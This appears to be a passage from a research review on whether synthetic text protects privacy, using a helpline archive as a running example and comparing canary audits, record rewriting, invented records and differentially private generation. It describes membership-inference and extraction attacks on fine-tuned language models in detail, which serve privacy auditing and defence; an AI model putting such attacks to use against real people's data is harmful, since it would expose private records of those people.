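The audits by Meeus and colleagues and by Mitchell and colleagues probably overstate the risk to a caller whose secret appears only once, because their main results depend on 10 to 16 copies of each canary. With three copies, Mitchell and colleagues' detector caught between 1.8% and 2.8% of the canaries at a false positive rate of 1%, not much better than the 1% that guessing would catch. They report no results for synthetic text when each canary had one copy. Amin and colleagues repeated the word-pair attack on three other datasets with 500 planted canaries, and they don't mention extra copies. For ordinary fine-tuning, the attack's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. Repeated secrets are realistic for some callers, however, because people who contact a helpline several times often repeat themselves.

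Meeus and colleagues also assume an attacker who knows the rest of the archive, the training procedure, the prompts and the decoding settings. This assumption is appropriate for an audit, which should test the worst case, but few strangers would know this much about a helpline.

Other differences could make the support line riskier than these experiments suggest. Its archive has only 10,000 messages, while the Enron e-mails and the datasets of Meeus and colleagues range from about 43,000 to 465,000 texts. Each record tends to have more influence in a smaller archive. Both audits also used only one pass of fine-tuning over the data. An operator with little data might use several passes, which usually increases memorisation.

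Membership inference is only a proxy for harm. Meeus and colleagues defend its use, arguing that a corpus that resists it also resists worse attacks, such as reconstructing a record. A failed attack is therefore reassuring if the attack was strong. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because the attacker already has the full text of the message and learns only that it was in the archive. A husband who finds a message his wife sent to the helpline gains nothing from the attack, but if he had found the same words in an unsent draft, he could learn that she had sent them. Testing Alice's message also doesn't show whether the synthetic text leaks what Bob wrote about her divorce.

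The evidence on who is most at risk is mixed. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung argue, largely from studies of tables and health records, that synthetic data moves risk from typical people to unusual ones, because a generator blends common records while rare ones stand out. For text, random tokens left the fewest traces in both audits. But Mitchell and colleagues' stronger detector recognised odd e-mails more easily than real ones, which suggests that the people most exposed are those whose messages are unusual but still resemble the rest of the archive, such as the caller with the rare diagnosis.

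### What a privacy claim should state

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung do not want to ban synthetic data or require differential privacy everywhere. They propose that researchers say whether they use synthetic data merely to reduce risk or as evidence of privacy. The first use needs no further justification. For the second, they set a Minimum Privacy Claim Standard with three conditions:

- Threat model: who the attacker is assumed to be, and what the data should stop them from inferring.
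- Scope: which risks the claim covers and which it leaves out.
- Evidence: at least one form of support, such as a stated ε, an attack-based audit or separate results for the people most at risk.

Under this standard, the support-line operator would need to make a more specific claim than that the corpus preserves privacy. It might claim that a reader who has only the published messages is unlikely to recover a phone number that one caller left once. It could support this with an audit using canaries that open like real messages and end in made-up numbers. It would also have to state that the audit did not cover secrets callers told about other people, or descriptions a neighbour might recognise.

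One objection is that organisations often use synthetic data only to avoid handing real records to more people, and that a full audit would be impractical. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung accept this use, as long as nobody cites it as proof of privacy. But under their exemption, an operator could describe its corpus as a way to reduce risk and skip the audit, and most readers would still assume that "synthetic" meant "private".

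Another objection is that no test can prove the absence of leaks, so a clean result may be the best evidence anyone can get. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung reply that people should treat such a result as provisional. That is fair, but how reassuring a clean result should be depends on the attack. With ten copies of each canary, Mitchell and colleagues' synthetic e-mails would have seemed almost perfectly safe under the word-pair attack without reference models, but the detector showed that they were not.

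Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung partly agree with people who would settle for clear disclosure of what synthetic data does and doesn't protect against, but say that disclosure alone can't establish which risks have fallen, or by how much. Zhao and Zhang (2025) support this point in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*. They examined four ways of training models on synthetic data without formal guarantees and reached vastly different conclusions about the privacy of each, so a reader can learn little about privacy from the label "synthetic".

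The standard's main weakness is that it is easy to meet, because it sets no maximum ε and no minimum strength for an audit. A membership test on eight people could count as evidence. But readers who know the test covered eight people can judge how little it proves, which they couldn't do if the publisher said only that the data is synthetic.

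## Rewriting, generation from scratch and generation with a formal guarantee

The support line's original plan was to fine-tune a model on the archive and publish what it writes. Nothing in that method limits what leaks. The operator has three alternatives, which differ in how much they take from real callers and therefore in what the operator can promise:

| Method | What it takes from the archive | What the operator can promise |
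|---|---|---|
| Inventing every message | Nothing | No caller's message influenced the corpus |
| Rewriting each message | The content of every message, with changes | Good results in tests of particular secrets |
| Generating with differential privacy | Patterns that no single message can change much | A limit on the influence of every message |

### Inventing every record

Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Privasis*, created 1.4 million records full of personal details without using any private documents. They wanted to give privacy researchers something to work on, for example to train tools that remove such details. Their pipeline works as follows:

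1. A program draws a first name from a US government database of social security applications and adds attributes such as sex, age and income.
2. A language model lists several documents that might concern this person and several situations in which someone might write them. The program picks from each list at random.
3. The model chooses a format and writes a draft.
4. The model revises the draft up to three times. Each revision gets a score that combines two things: whether another model finds it more specific and realistic than the current draft, and whether it makes the whole collection more varied. The program keeps the revision if the score is above 0.5.
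5. The model labels the personal details, about 39 per record.

Seven readers who didn't know where the texts came from judged 113 of 128 invented records natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 texts written by people.

If the support line worked this way, its corpus could not reveal whether anyone had contacted the line, provided that whoever wrote the prompts borrowed nothing from the archive. Developers can also request rare and dangerous cases instead of waiting for them to occur, as Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) point out in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, a survey of invented conversations between patients and medical staff. The operator could have a model write 500 messages from people with rare illnesses, even though the archive contains only a few.

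Kim and colleagues also state that their approach eliminates privacy risks to actual individuals. That goes too far, because the models that wrote the records were trained on text about real people. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 68% of the records and GPT-4.1 Mini another 22%, and OpenAI has not published the training data of either. A memorised address or medical history could turn up in an invented record. The revision step might make this more likely, since it favours specific details.

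To check for this, the researchers looked up 100 of the invented people with Gemini 2.5 Pro's web research tool. Five answers were off-topic. In 15 cases the tool returned several real people with the same or a similar name, but their other details didn't fit. In three cases it reported an exact match, but the researchers found large differences in age and contact details. It classified the rest as invented. In a larger check, GPT-5 with web search classified none of 1,000 people as real.

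These results are encouraging, but finding no matches among 1,000 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In 1.4 million records, that could be up to 4,200 real people. The actual number is probably much lower, since the program draws many of the attributes at random. But the checks can find only people who have left traces on the web, and they covered the profiles, not the stories in the records, so they would have missed a real patient's history under an invented name.

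The risk from the generating model's own training data affects strangers on the web more than the line's callers. The other two methods share this risk because they also start from a pretrained model. The bigger drawback of generating from scratch is that readers learn nothing about real callers. In *Privasis*, for example, ages are spread evenly because the program generated them that way. A researcher who counted the worries in an invented support-line corpus would be measuring how a language model portrays people in crisis. Apartsin and Aperstein add that when models are trained on invented conversations, most studies also test them only on invented ones, so there is still little evidence of how well they handle real conversations.

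### Borrowing only the style

Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, used a method between rewriting and generation from scratch to train a model to assign billing codes to doctors' notes. In a secure environment, they reduced real documents to abstract descriptions of structure and writing style, leaving out details about the patient. They then picked a diagnosis code at random, had a model add other plausible diagnoses, and had it write a note that included these diagnoses and followed one of the descriptions. The synthetic notes would therefore draw on the structure and style of a real patient's notes without taking a rare diagnosis from them.

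Training on these notes raised the model's F1 score for exact diagnosis codes from 0.18 to 0.70. The test notes were also synthetic, so this doesn't establish how well the model would code real ones. Cook and colleagues call the data privacy-preserving. This claim is plausible, but it depends on the descriptions omitting everything distinctive, and the method adds no noise to limit the damage if one of them doesn't.

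### Rewriting one record at a time

A researcher who wants to know what callers say needs text that stays closer to the archive. The operator could have a language model rewrite each message. Zhao and colleagues, who used invented medicine names as canaries, tested how well this protects people when someone trains a model on the rewritten records.

They generated 5,000 artificial patient records with Synthea, a program that simulates medical histories, and added 100 canaries. Each canary combined the medical history of an ordinary record with a made-up identity and a made-up medicine. They divided the canaries into five groups of 20 and included them 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, which brought the total to 7,340 records. They then trained two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, in six ways:

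- Direct fine-tuning used the records unchanged.
- Scrubbing used OpenAI's Privacy Filter to replace names, addresses and similar details with placeholders.
- Goldfish left about a quarter of the tokens out of the training penalty, so the model had gaps in what it learned. The gaps depend on the surrounding words, so identical copies have identical gaps.
- DP-SGD, the private training method, used an ε of 8 per record.
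- Plain rewriting asked a model to paraphrase each record and preserve every medical fact.
- Privacy-aware rewriting asked a model to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible invented ones and leave common details alone.

They tested for leaks in two ways. In the first, they gave the model the original record up to the medicine and measured how well it predicted the name. In the second, they asked it a question, such as which medicine beginning with M a named patient had been prescribed. They also used the original record as context to rank each medicine's name against 6,300 made-up names that the model had never seen. On the exposure scale used for planted secrets, a score of 12.62 bits means that the right name ranked first, and random ranks would average about 1.44 bits.

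| Training | Exposure, Qwen | Exposure, gpt-oss | Ranked first, Qwen | Ranked first, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 1.39 | 0% | 0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 12.22 | 10.98 | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbing | 12.16 | 10.76 | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.38 | 8.90 | 53% | 37% |
| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 7.85 | 4.91 | 30% | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 4.03 | 24% | 6% |
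| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 4.46 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 5% | 1% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 1.74 | 1.56 | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbing made almost no difference, because a medicine isn't an identifier and the filter has no category for it. In the published example, the filter also left the patient's date of birth in place.

After direct fine-tuning, Qwen had a 16% chance of producing the medicine in a single attempt if it appeared once in the training data, and a 99% chance if it appeared 64 times. With scrubbing, the figures were 7% and 94%. With Goldfish, the chance levelled off at 30% to 40%. Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 reduced it to between one in a billion and one in a thousand, and DP-SGD kept it below one in 100 billion however many copies there were. With privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5, the typical canary was as safe as if the model had never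 been trained on it, but there were exceptions, including one with 16 copies that the model still produced 0.5% of the time.

The researchers measured capability by how well a model predicted unseen records and the last medicine in each. Privacy-aware rewriting came close to direct fine-tuning, while DP-SGD did worse than most of the other methods. But 7,340 records is fewer than the tens of thousands that Ponomareva and colleagues recommend for private fine-tuning, so this comparison tests DP-SGD on a small dataset, where it is weakest.

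### Choosing and checking the rewriter

The choice of rewriter mattered a lot. Larger models and later versions of GPT-5 generally protected the canaries better, probably because they are better at recognising distinctive details. Letting the rewriter reason before answering usually helped, but more reasoning didn't reliably help more. Having it summarise each record and then expand the summary brought no consistent benefit. Training once on five different rewrites of each record was also not consistently better than training five times on the same rewrite.

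Zhao and colleagues also asked whether an operator could skip the training and have a model inspect the rewrites instead. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each record with its rewrite and scored privacy and quality separately. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between these scores and the measured results, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.89 between the privacy scores and measured protection, but −0.64 between the quality scores and measured capability, so rewrites with higher quality scores tended to produce less capable models.

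The privacy score could therefore help an operator choose between rewriters. It doesn't establish that any rewriter is safe, because it could rank them well even if they all leak. The quality score is misleading, perhaps because the judge gives polished text higher marks. *EPSVEC* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a model scored machine-written film reviews higher than real ones, although the machine-written reviews were more uniform and less like what people write.

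### What a rewritten record still contains

The comparison measures what leaks from a model trained on the rewrites, but the support line wants to publish text. A plain rewrite of one of the sample records still gives the patient's name, address, date of birth and medicines. A model trained on that rewrite might rarely repeat these details, but anyone could read them in a published corpus.

Even the privacy-aware results may understate the risk of publishing the rewritten text. Both tests used the original patient's details. If the rewriter changed the name and address but missed the medicine, the model would have learned the medicine in a different context, so the original wording would be less likely to make the model produce it. Anyone reading the published corpus could still see the medicine.

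A rewritten record also still describes one person. In another printed example, GPT-5.5 gave a 29-year-old woman a new name, address and age and removed the made-up medicine, but it kept her miscarriage, heart disease, pneumonia and housing problems. Each of these is common enough to leave unchanged, but a relative might recognise the combination. The weaker rewriter changed more and made the record less accurate, turning the same patient's normal pregnancy into an ectopic one.

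Repetition also makes a secret more likely to leak, because the rewriter handles each copy separately. Suppose it misses 2% of copies. If a caller mentions the secret in 64 messages and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

If the messages about Alice's divorce are rewritten separately, the rewriter might call her Melissa in one and Eleanor in another, which would make the story harder to piece together. But Bob's question about custody contains nothing rare, so the rewriter would probably leave it unchanged. Rewriting messages separately would also make the conversation hard for a researcher to follow. Zhao and colleagues say that their rewriting methods have no formal guarantee, and their evidence is limited to one kind of secret in one kind of record.

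### Why anything computed from a private result stays private

The guarantee of differential privacy extends to any text that a privately trained model writes, provided that producing the text doesn't use the archive again. This property is called post-processing.

The proof is short. Let M be a training procedure that satisfies differential privacy, D and D′ two archives that differ by one message, and g any later calculation, such as sampling 100,000 messages from the trained model. Choose any set T of possible corpora, for example all those that contain the caller's phone number. For now, suppose that g involves no chance. The corpus then falls in T exactly when the trained model falls in the set S of models that g turns into such a corpus. Therefore

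Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

If g involves random choices, as sampling does, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and so also on average. The output of g has the same ε and δ as its input, whatever g does and however much text it produces.

An operator can easily break the condition by accident. It might delete every synthetic message that closely resembles a real one as an extra precaution, but this uses the archive again, and the resulting gaps could reveal something about the real messages. Choosing the best synthetic messages by comparing them with real ones has the same problem. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest setting aside part of the privacy budget for such steps. To stay within a total ε of 10, for example, an operator could allocate 9 to training and 1 to a private method of selection.

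### Four ways to generate text with a guarantee

Every method has to add noise at the point where it takes information from the archive.

*Private fine-tuning* adds noise during training. The developer puts a short label before each text, such as the product type and score for a review, and fine-tunes a model on the labelled texts with DP-SGD. The developer then supplies labels to sample as many new texts as needed. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this the best method for quality if there is enough data and computing power.

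*Private prediction* adds noise while the model writes. The program puts different real messages into many separate prompts, each asking for a similar message. At each step, it combines the model's predictions for the next token, using noise or a random choice to limit any single prompt's effect, and adds the chosen token to all the prompts. Each token uses some of the privacy budget, so this method suits only small amounts of text. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 real examples yield about 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens at an ε of 10. At that rate, the support line would get about 250 synthetic messages. Some versions save budget by using an ordinary model's prediction wherever the private data would make little difference.

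*Private selection*, usually called private evolution, does not train a model on the archive or put the archive into a prompt. A model writes a pool of candidates from a general description. For each real message, the program finds the most similar candidate and gives it one vote. It adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the candidates with the most votes, has the model rephrase them, and repeats the process. This can work with fewer than 1,000 real messages and a strict ε. But it can only select text that the model can write without seeing the archive, so it needs a good starting pool. *MAPLE* (2026) tries to improve the pool by first releasing descriptive data about the archive with differential privacy.

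*Dataset vectors* are the method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues. A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The program averages the hidden states over a real message x⁺ and over a machine-written message x⁻ of the same kind, and takes the difference. It shrinks any difference longer than a limit C, averages over n pairs and adds noise:

v = (1/n) × Σ clip(h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)) + noise

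Here h is the average hidden state, and the vector v points from what the model would normally write towards what real people wrote. While generating, the program adds a multiple of v to the hidden states at every step. One of the n messages can move the average by at most 2C/n, so with C at 5.5 and 500 messages, the noise has to hide a change of only 0.022. The program calculates the noisy vector once and can then generate any number of texts of any length.

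### What they achieve on the same task

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared their method with private prediction and private selection at an ε of 5, generating 2,000 reviews where possible. They used MAUVE, which has a maximum score of 100%, to measure how closely the synthetic reviews as a whole resembled real ones. They also trained a classifier on the synthetic reviews and measured how accurately it could tell whether real reviews were positive or negative.

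| Method | MAUVE, 25,000 film reviews | Accuracy | MAUVE, 560,000 business reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private selection | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.4% | 81.6% |
| Private prediction | 14.9% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 91.3% |
| Dataset vectors | 72.3% | 84.3% | 62.9% | 83.8% |
| Real reviews | 89.3% | 90.7% | 95.9% | 93.6% |

Dataset vectors did much better on the smaller collection, and private prediction did much better on the larger one, where it had more data to draw on. The comparison puts private selection at a disadvantage because it used a model trained to follow instructions, while the other two methods used a version without that training. Dataset vectors also scored only 8.4% for resemblance on the film reviews when used with the instruction-following model.

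Accuracy on reviews is a weak test of what the synthetic text preserves, as Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *ContinuousBench*. Modern models can tell a good review from a bad one without any further training. Liu and colleagues therefore tested facts that no model could already know. One dataset described invented creatures, with each fact in about 200 separate records. The other consisted of recent news, with at least 200 articles supporting each answer. They trained a generator on about 200,000 records, had it write a synthetic corpus, trained a fresh copy of the same model on that corpus, and asked it questions. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B:

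| What the model trained on | Creatures, correct answers | News, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| The real corpus | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic text without privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Ordinary synthetic text passed on nearly all the facts, while private synthetic text passed on almost none, even at an ε far too large to guarantee much privacy. The private runs also took about 5.3 times as much computing. The private text still looked right, with a MAUVE score for the creatures of 0.73 at an ε of 10, compared with 0.83 without privacy. Someone skimming such a corpus would see the right style and topics and could easily trust incorrect facts.

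Private selection did no better. With a smaller model, it led to 0.2% correct answers about the creatures, compared with 1.0% for a model with no further training. This is expected, because a model can't generate facts it was never given.

These losses come from the training method, not from the definition of differential privacy. At an ε of 10 per record, the group limit for a fact that appears in 200 records is an ε of 2,000, which is too loose to have any practical effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping causes part of the loss, because names and numbers produce unusually large gradients. Training the final model privately on the real records, without any synthetic text, gave results nearly as poor. Better methods might therefore recover common facts without weakening the guarantee, but none of the methods they tested did.

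### A release of 100,000 messages

Suppose the support-line operator privately fine-tunes a generator with an ε of 2 per training message and a δ of 1 in 25,000. The operator then samples 100,000 messages from the generator and publishes them all. Because sampling is post-processing, the whole release has an ε of 2. The ε would be the same if the operator published a million messages or the model itself.

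Take the caller's phone number first, and suppose that each synthetic message contains one random ten-digit number. If the caller's message had not been in the archive, the chance that the number appeared anywhere in the corpus would be about 100,000 in ten billion, or 0.00001. Including the message can raise this to at most

e² × 0.00001 + 0.00004 = 0.000114

That is about one in 9,000 for the whole corpus. The unprotected model in the running example had a 0.00035 chance of writing the number in each message, so 100,000 messages would contain it about 35 times.

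Three messages mention Alice's divorce. In a corpus this large, a message about some woman called Alice who is getting divorced could easily appear by chance and would reveal little. A more harmful message would also include her town and her three children. Suppose the chance of such a message appearing somewhere in the corpus would be 0.00001 if the archive contained none of the three real ones. The ε for the group of three is 6, and δ grows to (1 + e² + e⁴) × 0.00004, or about 0.0025. The limit is then

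e⁶ × 0.00001 + 0.0025 = 0.0065

This is about one in 150, nearly 60 times the limit for the phone number. It still meaningfully limits a very specific disclosure, even though an ε of 6 hardly limits membership inference. For the three messages to have a combined ε of 2, the operator would have to train with an ε of about 0.67 per message, which requires more noise.

Unless someone counts the messages about the divorce, though, the operator can't tell Alice how strong her protection is.

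In practice, her secret would probably be much safer than one in 150 implies. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, facts from 200 records rarely survived at an ε of 10, so a fact from three messages would be very unlikely to survive at an ε of 2. Unfortunately, so would anything useful that only three callers mentioned. With just 10,000 messages to learn from, the generator might not even produce good text.

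### Measured protection or a guarantee?

Privacy-aware rewriting is a large improvement for an organisation that would otherwise train on raw medical notes. On average it protected the canaries almost as well as DP-SGD, and the resulting models were more capable. A guarantee also protects nobody if the text is so poor that the organisation gives researchers the real records instead.

But an average can hide serious failures. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, Qwen ranked the secret first for five of the 100 canaries. The researchers could find those five because they had invented the secrets. In a real archive, nobody would know which callers the rewriter had failed to protect, or whether another attack would expose more of them. With differential privacy, the limit applies to every record, including those with secrets nobody thought to test for.

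The formal guarantee in the October comparison was weaker than the measurements suggest. An ε of 8 already allows almost perfect membership inference, and for a canary with 64 copies, group privacy guarantees only an ε of 512. DP-SGD protected those canaries very well, but the evidence for this is empirical, as it is for rewriting. An operator who chooses differential privacy for its guarantee needs a small ε and a sensible definition of a record, and both make the text worse.

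Rare cases are the hardest for every method to protect. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) attacked synthetic text from private fine-tuning, private selection and dataset vectors, all using a model with one billion weights. They targeted real records that appeared only once, comparing unusual records with randomly chosen ones. When the generator had ordinary fine-tuning, the best attack on unusual records had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 in three of the four datasets. It caught 34% to 61% of members with at most 5% false positives. A record can therefore leak seriously even if it appears only once. These datasets had about 4,000 to 5,000 records, so an archive the size of the support line's could face a similar risk.

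Private fine-tuning with ε between 0.5 and 4 lowered the best AUC to between 0.52 and 0.65. Sun and colleagues also report that it reduced leakage less for unusual records than for random ones, and that a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage. This unevenness would be compatible with the guarantee, which only limits the maximum leakage.

The second of these findings may be mostly noise. Sun and colleagues tried 32 ways of scoring records and reported the best one for each setting, based on only 100 synthetic corpora. The best of 32 useless scores could plausibly reach an AUC of about 0.6 by luck. If vulnerability scores were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the top tenth of records would account for about 44% of the sum of the positive scores. They also found that different records leaked under different methods and that no feature of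 a record predicted its risk. This could mean, as they conclude, that the method determines who is exposed, but random scores would produce the same pattern.

The operator could combine rewriting with a formal guarantee by having a model rewrite each message separately, then training a generator on the rewrites with differential privacy. The original messages would keep the full guarantee, because changing one message still changes only one rewrite. The guarantee would also protect callers whose secrets the rewriter missed. But the resulting corpus would have the losses of both methods.

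None of these methods helps a researcher study the caller with the rare diagnosis. Privacy-aware rewriting replaces the illness with a false one, private training suppresses it, and generation from scratch invents a patient. Better methods may preserve facts that hundreds of callers share, but a limit on one record's influence has to suppress a true account of one unusual person. A researcher who needs such accounts will have to read real messages, under controls on who can see them and how they can be used.
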